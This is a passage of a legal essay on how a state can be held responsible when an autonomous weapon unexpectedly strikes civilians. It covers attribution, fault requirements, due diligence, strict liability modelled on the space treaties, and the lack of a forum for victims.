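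The definition in the adopted text also complicates precautions taken in advance. It covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network of sensors and weapons the combination may change during an operation. A sensor might find a target, a second system confirm it and a third attack it. A state that tested each component separately might never have tested the combination that carries out the attack, so it would have trouble judging the "specific features" on which Geiß's graded duty partly depends.

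States also disagree about the text's legal effect. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said before the adoption that the text creates no new obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that accepting the wording doesn't mean recognizing it as customary law. Geiß's argument doesn't depend on the text creating a new duty, because he always maintained that the duty already exists and only its content is missing. Even a non-binding text can help show what a reasonable state would do. But Türkiye called it merely a technical reference, which would make it harder for a claimant to use the text against a state that ignored it.

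In October 2026 Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the main committees at November's Review Conference, proposed negotiations with fifteen days of meetings in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. But the parties failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) that they decided on 20 November to keep working on a text until 2028 and left it to the expert group to recommend whether it should be binding.

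More than ten years after Geiß asked for detailed duties, states have discussed most of the measures he had in mind but have not made any of them a binding requirement specific to autonomous weapons. If one of these weapons hits a bus full of civilians in 2027, a claimant alleging a lack of care will have to piece together the standard of care from general humanitarian law, non-binding texts and the state's own manuals.

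## Establishing state responsibility after an unlawful strike

In Geiß's hard case, a thoroughly tested and properly authorized weapon unexpectedly violates the law, although its commander neither intended the violation nor was negligent. Suppose a drone searching for enemy supply trucks destroys a bus and kills thirty civilians. To win compensation from the state that sent the drone, the victims' government has to establish both attribution and breach.

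### Attributing the strike to the state

For Geiß, attribution is the easy step, because an officer of the state sent the drone.

Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, reaches the same result but thinks it needs more argument. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, codified the rules on state responsibility in 2001, and they recognize only human conduct. Boutin doubts that the conduct of an operator who has formal power to abort an attack, but only seconds to use it, is a sufficient basis for attribution. She looks instead to the people who chose the weapon, set its limits and ordered its use, because they could find out how reliable it was. Since someone always makes these decisions, she concludes that states face no "responsibility gap".

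Her reasoning assumes a causal link between a human decision and the violation. Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that a claimant need not prove this link. The disagreement hardly affects the bus case, because the drone would not have flown if no one had sent it.

Pacholska also considers a future weapon that could change its own rules of operation. She proposes changing the law to treat such a weapon as an agent of the state, so that its acts would directly be the state's acts. Otherwise, the state's responsibility would depend on a wrongful decision by the commander, who might then face military justice for a malfunction he could not foresee. Boutin is wary of the idea because it lends support to the claim that machines could have legal personality, a claim Geiß also rejects.

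Attribution is harder when the person at fault is not a soldier. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, explain that a private programmer's conduct is attributed to the state only if the state directed or controlled it, or adopted it as its own. Attribution is also harder if a state gives its drones to a foreign armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) required proof that the state had directed or enforced the violations themselves, but the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted overall control of the group. An article in the journal Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) favours the tribunal's looser test, because opaque algorithms make specific direction extremely hard to prove. These problems do not arise in Geiß's case,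 where a member of the state's own forces deploys the weapon.

### Whether an unintended strike breaks the law

Breach is harder, because some rules require fault and others don't. Geiß gives no examples of either kind and considers the sorting unsettled.

The law of neutrality is a fairly clear example of a rule with no fault requirement. Warring states must keep out of neutral territory, so a state breaks the rule if its drone strays across a neutral border, whatever the operator intended. Proportionality is different because, as Bo and colleagues point out, it prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm, rather than all attacks that turn out to cause it. A machine has no expectations in the legal sense, so a court would have to ask what the people who planned the attack could reasonably have foreseen.

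The bus falls under the rule of distinction, where lawyers disagree most. Additional Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack". Some scholars read this as an objective ban. They point out that the Protocol separately makes it a grave breach to attack civilians wilfully, and argue that the word would be unnecessary if the basic rule already required intent. Others reply that nobody can make civilians the object of an attack by accident. On their reading, an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't violate the rule.

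Pacholska finds more support for the second reading, though not much. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which the two countries had set up after their war, did not dispute that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property, but it found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. The ruling matters because few tribunals decide whether a state, rather than an individual, has broken humanitarian law. But the commission had limited itself to serious violations, so the ruling is weaker evidence about ordinary ones. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also taken positions that make the commander's intent or honest belief important. These positions count as evidence of the law, but the three governments have an obvious interest in avoiding liability for their mistakes.

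Payments to victims don't settle the question either. States often compensate families without admitting that they owe anything (*ex gratia*), and some lawyers infer from this that honest mistakes are lawful. But the United States also made *ex gratia* payments after its 2015 air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, a strike that many people considered an obvious violation.

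States have taken opposite positions on malfunctions. In a 2021 working paper, quoted by Bo and colleagues, the United States said that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland argued in 2017 that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm even when a malfunction causes them. If the American view is right, the government whose citizens died on the bus may have no claim.

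It might still win by showing that someone failed to take feasible precautions. Pacholska illustrates this with a military base whose automatic defences detect armed people approaching in the dark. They are villagers carrying machetes to protect themselves from the fighters pursuing them. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they mistakenly confirm hostile intent, and he authorizes fire. Pacholska considers this a tragic mistake rather than a violation if no other precaution was feasible. In the other version, the system fires without confirmation. She finds a breach of both precaution and distinction, because the army did not do everything feasible to verify the target. Applying her reasoning to the drone makes Geiß's case rarer than it first appears. If an operator could have recognized the bus on the camera feed, a state that skipped that check was at fault, however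 well it had tested the drone.

The commander's innocence is also open to question. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports an argument that knowingly deploying an unpredictable weapon can itself be reckless. This argument could apply to the commander, because Geiß's phrase "predictable unpredictability" suggests that the weapon's unpredictability is foreseeable. If the commander knew that the drone might attack civilians, he is blameless only if the risk was so small after testing that accepting it was reasonable.

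Even where a rule doesn't require fault, a state may plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event or irresistible force beyond its control that makes compliance impossible. According to Pacholska, lawyers usually accept this plea for a simple mechanical malfunction. But under the 2001 articles, a state can't rely on it if it has assumed the risk of the event. Geiß's phrase helps the claimant here, because a government that fields drones knowing some will attack the wrong target has arguably assumed that risk.

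Human soldiers also make honest mistakes for which nobody is held accountable, so Pacholska attributes the accountability gap to humanitarian law rather than to AI. The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, objects that the two gaps cannot be cleanly compared and that the existing one shouldn't be treated as inevitable. That is a good reason to improve the law for all weapons, but Geiß needs a further reason to treat autonomous weapons separately. His claim that they are less predictable provides one only if it proves true in combat.

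### Proving what went wrong

Geiß accepts that the complexity of these systems may make it difficult to prove exactly what went wrong. Investigators might learn that the drone classified the bus as a truck but not why. The cause could be the training data, a damaged camera, enemy interference or an instruction entered months earlier.

Bo and colleagues also see some advantages for investigators, since digital logs could record what the sensors detected and who changed the settings. These logs may be more reliable than a frightened soldier's memory. But the deploying state holds them, and it has no general duty to publish its weapons reviews or internal investigations. In the Yemen war, for example, UN-appointed experts criticized the Saudi-led coalition's investigators in 2021 for frequently blaming civilian losses on "technical error" without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures.

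International courts can make it easier for a claimant to prove its case. After British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the ICJ ruled in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that Britain could rely on inferences and circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the area, but that this control did not by itself shift the burden of proof. By analogy, a court might draw inferences from a state's refusal to produce the drone's logs, but the claimant would still have to prove its case.

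### Geiß's two remedies

Geiß suggests two ways around these difficulties. States could create a liability regime that either requires no proof of fault (strict liability) or makes the defendant disprove it (presumed liability). They could also rely on the due diligence duties that apply before deployment. The effects differ according to what the evidence shows:

| Evidence about the state's care | Duty of due diligence | Presumed liability | Strict liability |
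|---|---|---|---|
| It was careless | Responsible | Liable | Liable |
| Nobody can establish whether it was careful | Not responsible | Liable | Liable |
| It took all reasonable care | Not responsible | Not liable | Liable |

Geiß's own case belongs in the bottom row if the state can show that it tested the drone carefully. Presumed liability solves the problem of missing evidence, but a careful state still escapes liability, as it would under a due diligence standard. Only strict liability provides compensation for the people on the bus.

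Geiß's statement doesn't fully address this result. He wants states to answer "whenever" the technology's risks materialize. Taken literally, that calls for strict liability, because a careful state's drone can still hit a bus. But he calls detailed due diligence obligations "central" and recommends that states clarify them, whereas he says only that a liability regime "could be designed" and needs further reflection. The measure he urges most firmly therefore doesn't resolve his own example of the bus.

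Geiß would reply that the two approaches should ideally complement each other, and together they cover every row. There is also a practical reason to begin with due diligence, since Geiß finds a basis for it in existing law, while Boutin notes that strict liability would require new rules. Making the duty of care very demanding, as Geiß proposes for cities, would leave fewer cases in the bottom row. It could not eliminate them, because a duty that a state breaches every time its weapon causes harm is strict liability.

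A claim based on due diligence may also fail to win compensation, because a state must repair only the injury that its breach caused. If the state never tested the drone in fog but the strike happened in sunshine, it may have breached its duty but owe nothing for the bus. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but it awarded Bosnia no financial compensation because Bosnia had not proved that Serbia could have averted the killings by doing what the law required.

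A claim is even less likely if nobody has been hurt yet. Bo and colleagues observe that states rarely invoke responsibility for failures such as inadequate training or a missing weapons review, because such a failure by itself seldom injures another state. So before a strike, whether a state meets the duty depends largely on its willingness to monitor and correct its own conduct.

Strict liability without a duty of care also has a weakness, because a state that considered only money would refuse any precaution that cost more than the compensation it saved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wrongful strike costs a state €1 million in compensation and that an operation produces two of them on average. A second sensor that halves the errors would save €1 million per operation, so the state would buy it for €900,000 but not for €1.1 million. Under a duty of care, a court could find that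 the sensor was a reasonable precaution even at the higher price. This is a better reason for combining the remedies than the one Geiß gives, which is only that they are compatible.

The choice also depends on how broadly lawyers may interpret existing rules. Binxin Zhang, in a 2024 chapter summarized by Geiß and Lahmann, argues that gaps in the law call for new, specific regulation rather than implausible interpretations. In the same handbook, Antonio Coco and Talita Dias see due diligence duties in customary law as a prudent way to complete the framework. Zhang's position is more convincing for the bottom row of the table. Judges can decide what reasonable care means, but they could hardly make a state that took such care pay unless the rule already allowed it.

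### The space treaties

Geiß cites the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Space Liability Convention of 1972 as precedents for strict liability, but doesn't describe their terms. Under the 1967 treaty, a state that launches an object into space is internationally liable for damage the object does to another state or its people, and the treaty doesn't mention fault. The 1972 convention is more precise and only partly supports him. It makes a launching state absolutely liable for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight. But if the state's satellite damages another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state is liable only when the damage is due to its fault.

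The distinction makes sense because people on the ground have not chosen to take part in space travel and can do little to protect themselves, while both operators of colliding satellites have accepted its dangers. In war, civilians are roughly like the people on the ground, and enemy soldiers are more like the other satellite operator. A convention on autonomous weapons could therefore impose strict liability for harm to civilians and keep the ordinary rules for harm to soldiers.

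The best-known claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor. It broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement, without admitting liability.

Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, which is the advantage Geiß wants for claimants. Still, it recovered only about half of what it claimed, and the process took three years even though nobody disputed whose satellite it was. The convention provides for a claims commission, but its decisions bind the parties only if they have agreed to that. States at war would have less reason to settle, and they might disagree about whose drone had struck and what it had hit.

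Geiß also mentions Volvo's pledge to be "fully liable" for accidents caused by its self-driving technology. A car maker can expect such a promise to win customers, and its product is not supposed to hurt anyone. Geiß himself says that applying strict liability to war needs more thought because weapons are "by definition designed to cause certain damage".

### What strict liability would cover in war

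Strict liability is difficult to apply in war because much of the damage is lawful. An army may destroy an enemy supply truck even if it expects to kill a passer-by, provided that the attack is proportionate and the army has taken feasible precautions. Ronen's *Avoid or compensate* explains that civilians injured in such an attack must bear their own losses. A strict liability regime would need a rule on whether they could claim compensation.

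Suppose an autonomous drone and a human pilot carry out identical lawful attacks on supply trucks, and each attack kills two passers-by. If the regime covered all civilian harm from autonomous weapons, the drone's victims would receive compensation and the pilot's would not. An army could avoid paying by sending pilots, even if they were less accurate. Ronen warns that a near-strict rule would probably disrupt the balance of powers and interests in the law of war. Defenders might, for example, place their forces among civilians to make attacks more expensive. The 1972 convention partly addresses this by reducing or removing liability when the claimant state caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence.

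A narrower regime would cover only strikes that break the law, like the one on the bus. Crootof (2016) proposes something close to this in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons*. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays compensation, and Crootof defines "war torts" as serious violations of humanitarian law for which states are responsible. She argues for strict liability and compares autonomous weapons to the dangerous machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which encouraged the growth of modern tort law. She thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely to succeed and may do harm.

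But the narrower regime still depends on the dispute over fault. If distinction prohibits only intentional attacks on civilians, the mistaken strike on the bus was not a violation, so the state would not be strictly liable for it. To cover such strikes, the drafters would have to define the wrong without reference to anyone's state of mind, perhaps by asking whether the attack would have been unlawful if the attacker had known all the facts. A soldier who knew that the vehicle was a civilian bus could not lawfully have attacked it, so the state would pay. The state would still not have to pay for an attack on a supply truck that was expected to kill two passers-by, and did, if the deaths were not excessive.

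Crootof later widened the proposal in *War Torts* (2022). She objects that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians suffer. Her broader approach would treat the drone's and the pilot's victims equally. However, it would also make the case for compensation depend much less on the special risks of autonomy, which are Geiß's reason for strict liability.

### Deterrence and the lack of a court

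One objection to state responsibility is that if the treasury compensates the victims, a commander or programmer may have no personal reason to be more careful. Criminal law may still punish a careless or malicious person, but in Geiß's case there is no such person to deter, so the useful question is whether the state will correct the weapon. State responsibility can require this because, as Boutin points out, the state may have to guarantee that the violation won't happen again. If hundreds of drones share faulty software, withdrawing or repairing them all could save more lives than convicting one officer.

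Finding a court is a more serious problem. Crootof explains that the law of armed conflict gives the families on the bus no individual international remedy. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, calls compensation under this law "depersonalized". Their government makes the claim instead, and may drop it or trade it away in a peace settlement. The ICJ can hear the case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Few enemies agree to a claims commission after a war, as Eritrea and Ethiopia did.

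A government may also not want to complain. If it invited the foreign army to help fight rebels, it would probably not sue an ally over a drone strike on its own citizens. Other states may in principle invoke responsibility for breaches of obligations owed to the international community as a whole and demand reparation for the victims, but they too would need a court with jurisdiction over the state that sent the drone.
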